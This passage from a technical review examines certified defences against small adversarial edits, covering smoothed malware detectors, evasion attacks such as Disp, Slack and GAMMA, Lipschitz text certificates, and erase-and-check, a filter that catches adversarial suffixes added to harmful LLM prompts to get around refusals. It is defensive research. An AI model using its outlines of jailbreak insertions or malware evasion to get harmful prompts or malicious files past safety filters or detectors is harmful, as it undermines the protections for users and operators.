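They used two collections of Windows files, each about half malicious. Sleipnir2 has about 70,000 files. Its malware comes from the public repository VirusShare, and its benign files from a Windows 7 machine with more than 300 software packages installed. VTFeed has about 278,000 files, sampled from two weeks of submissions to the scanning service VirusTotal in 2020. A VTFeed file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did. The collection leaves out files flagged by 1 to 39 products, which probably makes the task easier than it is in practice.

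### What remains of a file after heavy deletion

The published radii, given both in bytes and as shares of file size, imply that the median file in Sleipnir2 has roughly 240,000 bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, about 1,200 of those bytes remain, spread evenly over the file. A single byte reveals almost nothing about a program, but 1,200 are a good statistical sample of the file. At the same rate, a 228-word email keeps about one word, though that can be enough to identify spam.

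Such a sample contains hardly any intact code. A given pair of neighbouring bytes survives in one sample out of 40,000, so a sample of the median file keeps about six such pairs. A given three-byte instruction survives in one sample out of eight million. The base classifier therefore has to rely on broader properties, and Huang and colleagues suggest file size and the frequencies of byte values. Both can still be estimated well after deletion. The length of a sample typically gives the size of the median file to within 3%. If zeros make up 30% of the file, their share of a sample typically differs from this by little more than one percentage point.

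At a deletion rate of 99.9%, a given byte has only a 63% chance of appearing in at least one of the 1,000 copies the detector combines, so Huang and colleagues are wrong to argue that combining them lets the detector read almost the whole file. Combining copies also helps less than it might seem to, because the base classifier has to judge each copy on its own before the votes are counted.

A detector that relies on file size and byte frequencies may do well on a dataset only because of how its files were collected. Raff and colleagues warn about data gathered much as Sleipnir2 was, with malware from VirusShare and benign files from a clean Windows installation. Models trained on such data learned to recognise files "from Microsoft" and failed on files from other sources. Accuracy on VTFeed, where both classes come from the same feed, is therefore probably a better guide to performance in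 use.

### Accuracy and certified radius

Unsmoothed MalConv correctly classifies 98.9% of the test files in each collection. The next table shows the results of deletion smoothing on Sleipnir2, with 4,000 copies per certificate.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius in bytes | Ceiling | Median share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 0.002% |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 | 0.005% |
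| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 0.009% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 0.026% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 | 0.227% |

Up to a rate of 99%, deleting more bytes increases the radius without clearly reducing accuracy. The median radii are at or just below the ceiling throughout, so the deletion rate limits the radius much more than disagreement among the classifier's predictions does. At 99.5%, a radius of 137 requires that no more than six of the 4,000 copies be classified as the other class.

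The paper's headline result, also at this rate, is that the smoothed detector classifies 91% of the files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes.

The certified radius is tiny compared with the file. At the median, the radius of 137 bytes is 0.06% of the file, while CERT-ED's radius of six words is 2.6% of an average email. The share reaches 9% for the smallest files, which must have fewer than about 1,600 bytes. The copies of these files left after deletion contain about eight bytes on average, so the classifier can probably use little more than their length.

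The fall in accuracy at a 99.9% deletion rate may also have a technical cause. During training, Huang and colleagues kept at least 500 bytes of every file, the width of one MalConv window. In the tests, the median file keeps only about 240 bytes at this rate, so the base classifier receives copies shorter than any it was trained on.

Accuracy understates how much smoothing weakens malware detection. Because every detector has a fixed false alarm rate of 0.5%, almost all the additional errors are missed malware. On Sleipnir2, the share of malware that goes undetected rises from 1.8% without smoothing to 6.8% at a deletion rate of 99.5%.

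The loss is much larger on VTFeed. Accuracy falls to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97% and to 86.9% at 99%, with median radii of 22 and 68 bytes, again equal to the ceiling. With so few false alarms, an accuracy of 86.9% means the detector misses about a quarter of the malware. Huang and colleagues report no results on VTFeed at 99.5%, so it is unclear whether a 128-byte radius is achievable there at a tolerable error rate.

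### Masking bytes instead of deleting them

The experiments on Sleipnir2 also include randomized ablation, which masks bytes instead of deleting them. When the two methods mask or delete the same share of the file, deletion smoothing has higher certified accuracy at every radius, even though its certificate also covers insertions and deletions.

For files of this length, the two formulas give practically the same radius at the same confidence, so the difference must come from the base classifiers. Huang and colleagues found that training with masked bytes converged more slowly and to a worse result, even after they limited the size of the updates to the byte vectors.

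MalConv's design probably explains this. With 99.5% of the bytes masked, a window of 500 positions contains two or three real bytes. If the same share is deleted instead, the window contains 500 real bytes, drawn from a stretch of about 100,000. On text, masking and deletion performed about equally well, but RoBERTa, unlike MalConv, had learned to handle masks during its original training.

Huang and colleagues also argue that the comparison suggests their certificate is close to tight, since the ablation certificate is provably tight. This is weak evidence, because the two methods use different noise and separately trained classifiers. A detector with a loose bound can still do better if its votes are less evenly split.

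### Favouring the malicious class

The next table shows the experimental results of lowering the threshold for calling a file malicious. The deletion rate was 99.5%, and false alarms were again held at 0.5%.

| Share of malicious copies needed | Malware missed | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 10 |
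| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 0 |

A threshold of 5% gives nearly all of the benefit. It more than quadruples the median radius for malicious files without increasing the share of malware missed. Lowering the threshold to 1% adds only four bytes to the radius, and at 0.5% the radius shrinks because fewer votes are nearly unanimous.

The larger radius, 578 bytes, applies to malware in its original form, before the attacker disguises it. The operator usually sees only the disguised version. Certificates for files the detector calls benign have a median radius of ten bytes at the 5% threshold, so they typically rule out only originals that differ by very few edits. The larger radius is therefore useful for estimating how much an attacker would need to change a typical piece of malware to evade detection, but much less useful for checking an individual file that has passed.

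### Counting machine instructions

When the mechanism deletes whole machine instructions instead of bytes, accuracy stays within about a percentage point of the byte version's at deletion rates up to 99.5%. At a rate of 99.9%, accuracy is 86.1%, somewhat better than the byte version's. The median radii are the same as for bytes at every rate except the highest, where the median is 689 instead of 688.

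An edit to one instruction can change several bytes, but each byte outside an instruction, such as a byte in a header or data, still counts as one unit. The published shares imply that the median file has about 230,000 units, only slightly fewer than its number of bytes. Most units therefore seem to be single bytes, and counting by instruction helps only with changes to the code.

### Running time

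Certifying the 13,904 test files of Sleipnir2 at a deletion rate of 95% took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file. The unsmoothed model classified the same files in five minutes. Certification took 140 hours with instruction deletion and 210 hours with masking. On VTFeed, certification at a deletion rate of 97% took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds per file.

Most of this time probably goes into producing the copies. For a 1 MB file at a rate of 99%, drawing 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, and classifying them took 0.04 seconds on a graphics card. Huang and colleagues note that they did not optimise the first step, so it could be made considerably faster. Deletion also shortens training, with one pass through the data at this rate taking five and a half minutes, compared with half an hour for masking.

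### What 128 bytes protect against

The main argument that such a radius is useful in practice is the earlier finding that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of YARA rule matches. An attacker who changes those bytes can escape most of the rules, so small edits threaten tools that the industry uses. However, the figure concerns hand-written patterns. Whether the certificate is large enough depends on how many bytes an attacker has to change to evade a neural network, which the figure doesn't measure.

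Huang and colleagues tested this with five published attacks, using 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed:

- HField changes header fields that don't affect how the program works.
- HDOS changes parts of an old header that modern Windows ignores.
- Disp moves pieces of code to a new section and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- Slack overwrites unused regions of the file with calculated noise.
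- GAMMA appends sections taken from benign programs.

They ran Disp in two versions, one with full access to the model and one that uses only its scores, and counted these as two attacks. They had to make the smoothed detector differentiable to attack it with full access, so they applied deletion to the byte vectors instead of the bytes and averaged the copies' scores instead of counting votes.

Each cell in the last two columns gives three attack success rates in per cent: against unsmoothed MalConv, against the smoothed detector attacked directly, and against the smoothed detector using files made to fool unsmoothed MalConv. An attack succeeds if at least one of five attempts makes the detector classify the file as benign.

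| Attack | Median edit distance | Sleipnir2 | VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HField | 17 bytes | 0.6; 0; 0 | 1.0; 0; 0 |
| HDOS | 58 bytes | 0; 0; 0 | 0; 0; 0 |
| Disp, scores only | 17.2 KB | 0.8; 0; 0 | 10.9; 0; 0 |
| Disp, full access | 17.2 KB | 73.8; 56.7; 0.4 | 94.1; 74.5; 0 |
| Slack | 34.7 KB | 57.9; 85.3; 2.9 | 96.0; 43.9; 1.0 |
| GAMMA | 2.1 MB | 99.2; 54.1; 99.6 | 76.2; 100; 100 |

A radius of 128 bytes is larger than the median distance of HField and HDOS, but these two attacks rarely fool even the unsmoothed model. The attacks that work need more than a hundred times as many edits. On this evidence, the certificate mainly rules out attacks that would have failed anyway, although a better attack with small edits may exist.

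The smoothed detector in these tests also had a deletion rate of only 97%, which limits its radius to 22 bytes. Huang and colleagues write that HField and HDOS tend to fall within their certificates. But a typical HDOS attack makes 58 edits, so it can't fall within the certificate at this rate, though it would at 99.5%.

Smoothing has mixed effects on attacks beyond the certified radius. It lowers the success rate of Disp with full access by 17 to 20 percentage points, and files made to fool the unsmoothed model with Disp or Slack rarely fool the smoothed one. But a direct Slack attack on Sleipnir2 succeeds more often with smoothing than without.

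Attacking the smoothed detector directly can understate the danger. On Sleipnir2, GAMMA succeeded in 54.1% of cases when aimed at the smoothed detector, but the files it made for the unsmoothed model evaded the smoothed one in 99.6% of cases, and an attacker could use those files instead. The direct attack probably failed more often because it searched less effectively. As in the attacks on CERT-ED, the smoothed detector used only 100 copies per prediction, so its scores were noisy.

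Random deletion offers little protection against attacks that append benign material to malware. If an attacker appends 2.1 MB to a file of 240,000 bytes, only about a tenth of the bytes left in each copy after deletion come from the malware. Huang and colleagues compare this to the old trick of padding spam with harmless words.

A higher deletion rate couldn't extend the certificate to such attacks either. To certify 17,200 edits, roughly the size of a Disp attack, the mechanism could keep only about ten bytes of the median file, or about 42 with a decision threshold of 5%. Accuracy had already fallen to 83.7% when it kept 240 bytes.

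Some researchers doubt that the number of changed bytes limits malware authors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that malware authors already produce arbitrarily different files by packing or encrypting their code. If a file still works, changing 1,000 bytes leaves it as useful to them as changing ten, and doesn't necessarily make it more conspicuous. The paper still counts changed bytes to measure how difficult an attack is and to compare defences.

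Attacks that repeat small edits take longer when they need more edits, but Huang and colleagues concede that some attacks make millions of them. They present their threat model as a step towards a realistic one. Their model is stricter than necessary in one respect, since the certificate also covers altered files that no longer run.

### Guarantees for patches, appended bytes and features

Other certified detectors allow much larger changes but restrict where they can occur. In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who changes one contiguous stretch of the file. They divide the input into windows of equal size, classify each window separately with MalConv, and take the majority vote. The method uses no random copies, so its certificate holds with certainty.

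A stretch of b bytes can overlap at most ⌈b/w⌉ + 1 windows of size w, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each affected window can switch one vote from the winning class to the other, so the prediction is safe if the winning class leads by more than 2(⌈b/w⌉ + 1) votes.

Suppose a file is split into 100 windows of 20,000 bytes each, and 60 vote for malware. The 20-vote lead guarantees that the classification won't change if any single stretch of up to 160,000 bytes is overwritten, which is far more than random deletion can certify. But changing one byte in each of ten windows could produce a tie, so the guarantee covers only nine scattered substitutions. Inserting one byte near the front shifts the contents of every later window, so the bound no longer applies.

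Saha and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.18%, compared with 98.61% for MalConv, and a certified accuracy of up to 53.97%, depending on the size of the attack. These figures can't be compared directly with RS-Del's 91%, because the test files and the attacks covered are different.

Which restriction is more realistic depends on the attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that attackers usually place their material in specific locations instead of changing bytes all over the file. Its method therefore keeps one contiguous chunk in each copy and deletes everything else, which preserves code that random deletion would break up. The argument fits appended material well but fits Disp less well, because Disp moves code from various parts of the program.

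Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, instead summarise each file in 2,381 features, such as byte frequencies and header information, and certify a Euclidean distance between these summaries. To make each copy, they set a fifth of the feature groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the features in the remaining groups. The certified distance doesn't correspond to any fixed number of edits, because changing a single byte can affect several features.

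The certificate is also doubtful. Giri and colleagues use the radius formula for Gaussian noise, whose proof requires noise on every feature. In their method, each feature reaches the classifier unaltered in about 72% of the copies. Their main classifier consists of decision trees, whose output can change when a feature changes by an arbitrarily small amount, if that change crosses a branching point. In the worst case, a tiny change could therefore alter the answer on all of those copies and reverse the vote well inside the stated radius.

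## Edit guarantees obtained without random smoothing

Random deletion needs thousands of runs of the base classifier for each text, and its guarantee still has a small chance of being wrong. Other methods need no random copies, but each works only for certain models or edits. One proves a limit on how much one edit can change a network's output, another checks every shortened version of a text, and a third analyzes the whole set of texts that a list of rewriting rules can produce.

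### Limiting how much one edit can change the output

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, a method for classifiers that read text character by character. Suppose a network scores "sports" 2.5 points above every other topic, and no single edit can change this lead by more than one point. Two edits then leave a lead of at least 0.5, so the certified radius is 2. In general, the radius is the lead divided by the largest change per edit (the Lipschitz constant), rounded down. Finding the lead takes only one run of the network.

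The constant is a product of three factors, one for each stage of the network:

1. The network turns each character into a vector. The first factor is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer slides a window, usually ten characters wide, along the text. At each position it computes weighted sums of the vectors and sets negative results to zero. Each character passes through every place in the window, so the second factor adds up the sizes of the weights for all ten places.
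3. The network adds the results over all positions and converts the total into a score for each class. The third factor is the size of the difference between two classes' weights.

Conventional training gives a network a Lipschitz constant far too large for certification. On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, one conventionally trained network classified 89.0% of the sentences correctly, but its constant was about 2,850 and LipsLev certified none of its predictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps the overall constant at 1 or below. With this restriction, accuracy was between 63% and 67%, compared with about 56% for always choosing the more common class.

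The method does not cover Transformers. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and a single edit can change how their tokenizers group characters. Like earlier work on verification, the main experiments use a single convolutional layer. In separate tests, adding more layers lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks of this kind, calls the method a first step towards applying them to text.

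### A gap in the proof for insertions and deletions

The published constant is correct for substitutions in a network with one convolutional layer. Replacing a character changes one place in each of the ten windows that contain it, and the second factor accounts for exactly this change. A deletion also shifts the characters after it, so a window that spans the gap can change in several places.

The theorem is false for insertions and deletions at a window width of ten, which the experiments use on three of the four collections. A counterexample is a long text that alternates between "a" and "b", represented by ½ and −½, with a window whose ten weights alternate between 1 and −1. The first factor is 1 and the second is 10, so with a third factor of 1, one edit should change the output by at most 10. The ten windows that contain a given letter in the middle of the text alternately produce 5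 and 0, for a total of 25. Deleting that letter leaves nine windows that span the gap and produce a total of 10, so the output changes by 15.

The error is in the proof's step for the convolutional layer, which aligns the texts before and after the edit and assumes that one alignment is best for all ten positions in the window. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claimed guarantee.

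Multiplying the published constant by six repairs the result for any single edit at a width of ten, if each window that spans the gap is paired with the most similar window from before the deletion. A text with a published radius of 6 is therefore still safe against one insertion, deletion or substitution. Of 1,000 texts from the Fake-News dataset, 88.9% were correctly classified with a published radius of at least 1, but only 15.8% with a radius of at least 6. A more careful argument might allow a smaller constant.

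### Certified accuracy at one and two characters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested every text within one edit of the original, which gives an exact answer for any classifier. This is feasible because their alphabet is small, so an item from AG's News has at most 85,686 such texts. The table shows both results for the network that LipsLev certified best on each collection. The LipsLev columns use the published constant, so strictly they are guarantees against substitutions only.

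| Collection | Accuracy | One edit, every text tested | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

Testing every text always certified at least as many predictions as LipsLev, so these totals give no evidence that the gap in the proof led to false certificates at distance 1. They do show that the Lipschitz bound is loose on three of the four collections. For AG's News, it fails to certify more than a third of the predictions that no single edit can change.

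LipsLev's advantage is speed. It took about 0.01 seconds per news item, while testing every neighbour took 29 seconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report a speed-up of four to seven orders of magnitude, but the times in their table differ by factors of roughly 900 to 140,000, or three to five orders. At distance 2 a news item can have billions of neighbours, and the exhaustive test ran out of time.

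LipsLev certified longer texts more often. The certified news items averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network probably contributes too, because it adds up evidence over all positions, so the winning class's lead can grow with the length of the text while the Lipschitz constant stays the same.

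Random deletion was also tested on the same networks, again with edits counted in characters, at a deletion rate of 90%. On AG's News, it certified only 4.6% of the items at distance 1, compared with 38.8% for LipsLev. On SST2, it did better than LipsLev, with 22.4% against 14.6% for one version of the network.

This comparison is probably unfair to random deletion. The paper describes verifying the networks already trained for LipsLev and mentions no further training on shortened texts. A network that relies on sequences of ten characters will seldom recognise anything in text with nine out of ten letters missing. The smoothed version of one IMDB network classified only 6.9% of the reviews correctly. That is far worse than guessing between two classes, so many abstentions or an unbalanced test sample may have affected the result.

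CERT-ED's results on AG's News, obtained with a properly trained base classifier, can be roughly compared with those of LipsLev. Any single-character edit amounts to at most two word edits. At a deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED had a median radius of three words and an accuracy of 91.7%. At least 42% of the items were therefore correctly classified and certified against any single-character edit, slightly more than with LipsLev. CERT-ED's base classifier was RoBERTa, a much larger network than the one LipsLev used, so the difference does not show which certification method is better.

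### Checking every shortened version of a prompt

Language models refuse many harmful requests, but an attacker can sometimes get an answer by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence called erase-and-check. Before the model answers, erase-and-check runs a filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

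The guarantee holds because deletions can undo insertions. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to it. If the procedure checks every version of the prompt with up to d tokens removed, one of those versions is the original request. The filter flags that version, so the procedure rejects the prompt even if the filter does not flag the full prompt.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a suffix, the procedure removes one token at a time from the end, which takes d + 1 checks including the full prompt. For a block inserted anywhere, it must try removing every block of up to d consecutive tokens. For tokens scattered through the prompt, it must try removing every set of up to d tokens. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of 36 tokens.

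| Tokens the attacker may add | As a suffix | As one block anywhere | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4 | 106 | 7,807 |
| Up to 20 | 21 | 531 | about 55 billion |

For k separate blocks in a prompt of length n, the number of checks grows roughly as (nd)^k. Kumar and colleagues knew of attacks that add a suffix or a block, but none that scatter single tokens.

The procedure is certain to reject at least the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags without any attack. Kumar and colleagues measured this share at 92% for Llama 2, a language model instructed to judge each prompt, and 100% for DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task. These figures hold for every d and for all three kinds of attack. The DistilBERT result comes from only 120 test prompts, so at 95% confidence the filter could miss up to about 2.5% of similar prompts.

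The guarantee applies only to harmful prompts. A safe prompt can still be rejected, since a single flagged fragment is enough. For example, removing "not" from "How do I not break the law?" leaves a suspicious question. Anyone who can add words to another person's safe prompt could also get it rejected, although Kumar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because users have no reason to make their own prompts look harmful.

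To reduce these false alarms, they instructed Llama 2 to treat short, incomplete requests as harmless and trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts labelled as safe. When the procedure removed up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, it accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. For scattered insertions, where it removed up to six tokens, it accepted 99.2% of safe prompts with DistilBERT but took 28 seconds per prompt.

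These figures date from 2023, and the filters are far behind current models. The test was also easy in some respects. The safe prompts, which ChatGPT wrote, averaged only about 14 tokens, so there were few possible fragments. Allowing the removal of 30 tokens instead of 10 raised the time for inserted blocks only from 0.28 to 0.30 seconds, because most prompts had no more tokens to remove.

The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who replaces or deletes words of the original request. No shortened version would then match the original, and the filter might not recognise what is left. Kumar and colleagues suggest further work on changes to the request itself.

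### Why one flagged fragment can be enough

A smoothed classifier normally needs a majority because it protects all classes alike. Kumar and colleagues show that if the procedure rejected a prompt only when the filter flagged most of the shortened versions, it could not guarantee detecting a suffix longer than half the maximum number of removed tokens. The limit is even lower if the filter flags only a few fragments of the original request.

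Random deletion can also favour one class if the decision threshold is set low, as in the malware experiments. Suppose the filter flags 95% of the random copies of a harmful prompt, and the operator rejects any prompt with at least 5% of its copies flagged. The insertion bound then guarantees rejection with up to four added tokens at a deletion rate of 50%, and up to 27 at 90%. But a 16-token request keeps only eight tokens on average at 50% and fewer than two at 90%, so a filter could hardly flag 95% of the copies. In contrast, erase-and-check only needs the filter to recognise the complete request.

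For short prompts, erase-and-check is therefore the better choice. If an attacker scatters four tokens through a 16-token request, it needs 6,196 checks, about as many as the number of random copies in the CERT-ED experiments. But for a 200-token prompt, four scattered insertions require about 66 million checks. Randomized smoothing would still use the same number of copies, and a filter might still recognise a long request from half of its words.

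To save time, Kumar and colleagues also tested RandEC, which checks only a random selection of the shortened versions. When it checked 30% of the versions, with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. Such a selection includes the original request only about 30% of the time, so most detections must have come from other fragments.

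Kumar and colleagues give no certificate for RandEC. If the selection is uniform, one can guarantee a detection probability of about 30% for any request that the filter recognises, but an attacker could resubmit the prompt until it passed.

Two other fast variants use the filter to choose which tokens to remove. GreedyEC repeatedly removes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harmfulness score, and it detected over 94% of the attacked prompts after nine rounds. GradEC uses the filter's gradients and detected 76%. Neither has a guarantee. The attack in these tests targeted only DistilBERT, and one designed against the whole procedure might succeed more often.

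### Verifying a list of permitted changes

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) lets the user list the permitted changes as rules, whereas edit distance allows any word to change into any other. Each rule consists of a pattern, the possible replacements for whatever matches it, and the maximum number of times the rule may apply. The changes may not overlap.

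A rule might allow up to two deletions of words such as "are" and "at". It would turn "They are at school" into "They at school", "They are school" or "They school", and the classifier should give all of them the same class as the original. Other rules can duplicate a word, swap neighbouring letters or replace "nice" with "pleasant". A list of such rules can exclude changes that reverse the meaning, such as inserting "not", which an edit-distance certificate has to cover.

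A3T, a 2020 method, trains a network to withstand changes to its input text. It searches for harmful combinations of some edit rules and uses intervals for the others. An interval gives the lowest and highest value that a number in the network can take, so the method can calculate with ranges instead of separate texts. A3T's intervals cover only changes that preserve the length of the text, so it has to handle insertions and deletions by search.

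*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends the approach to certificates for LSTMs, which update a hidden state after each word they read. Altered texts that begin with the same words have the same hidden state up to the first difference. The paper's method, ARC, stores these shared states to avoid recomputing them (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, 2023). The four versions of "They are at school" contain 12 words in total but have only eight different beginnings, so eight updates are enough.

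With more rules, even the number of different beginnings becomes too large, so ARC also encloses groups of hidden states in intervals. If every possible output in the final intervals gives the same class, the prediction is safe for all the altered texts. This result is certain, but the intervals can include combinations that no real text produces. Suppose three synonyms have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest pair of intervals that contains them also contains (1, 1). If the network misclassifies that point, ARC cannot certify the prediction, even though none of the three synonyms changes it.

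Abad Rocamora and colleagues show why this approach cannot simply be extended to arbitrary edits. If any character may replace any other at any position, the intervals for each position have to include the whole alphabet, even when the attacker may change only one character. Together, the intervals then contain every possible text of that length, including texts from other classes. The paper describes ARC as able to handle a small number of changes. A few rules can still produce a very large number of altered texts, because they may apply at many places.

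### What each guarantee requires

The table compares the methods with random deletion.

| Method | Access to the model | Runs per text | Certainty | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | Predicted classes only | 5,000 in the CERT-ED experiments | 95% in those experiments | Any insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the radius |
| LipsLev | All weights of a specially trained convolutional network | 1 | Certain for substitutions, unproven at the published radius for insertions and deletions | Edits to single characters |
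| Erase-and-check | The filter's verdicts only | From d + 1 to billions | Certain if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text | Tokens added to a request that the filter recognises |
| ARC | All weights of an LSTM | One calculation with intervals | Certain | Changes on the user's list |

An operator who can use a model only through an online service cannot apply LipsLev or ARC, because both need the model's weights. Random deletion needs only the predicted classes, but in practice its base classifier also needs training on shortened texts, which the service may not allow. Erase-and-check worked with Llama 2 without further training, but when the attacker could insert a block anywhere, false alarms increased faster than with the specially trained DistilBERT.
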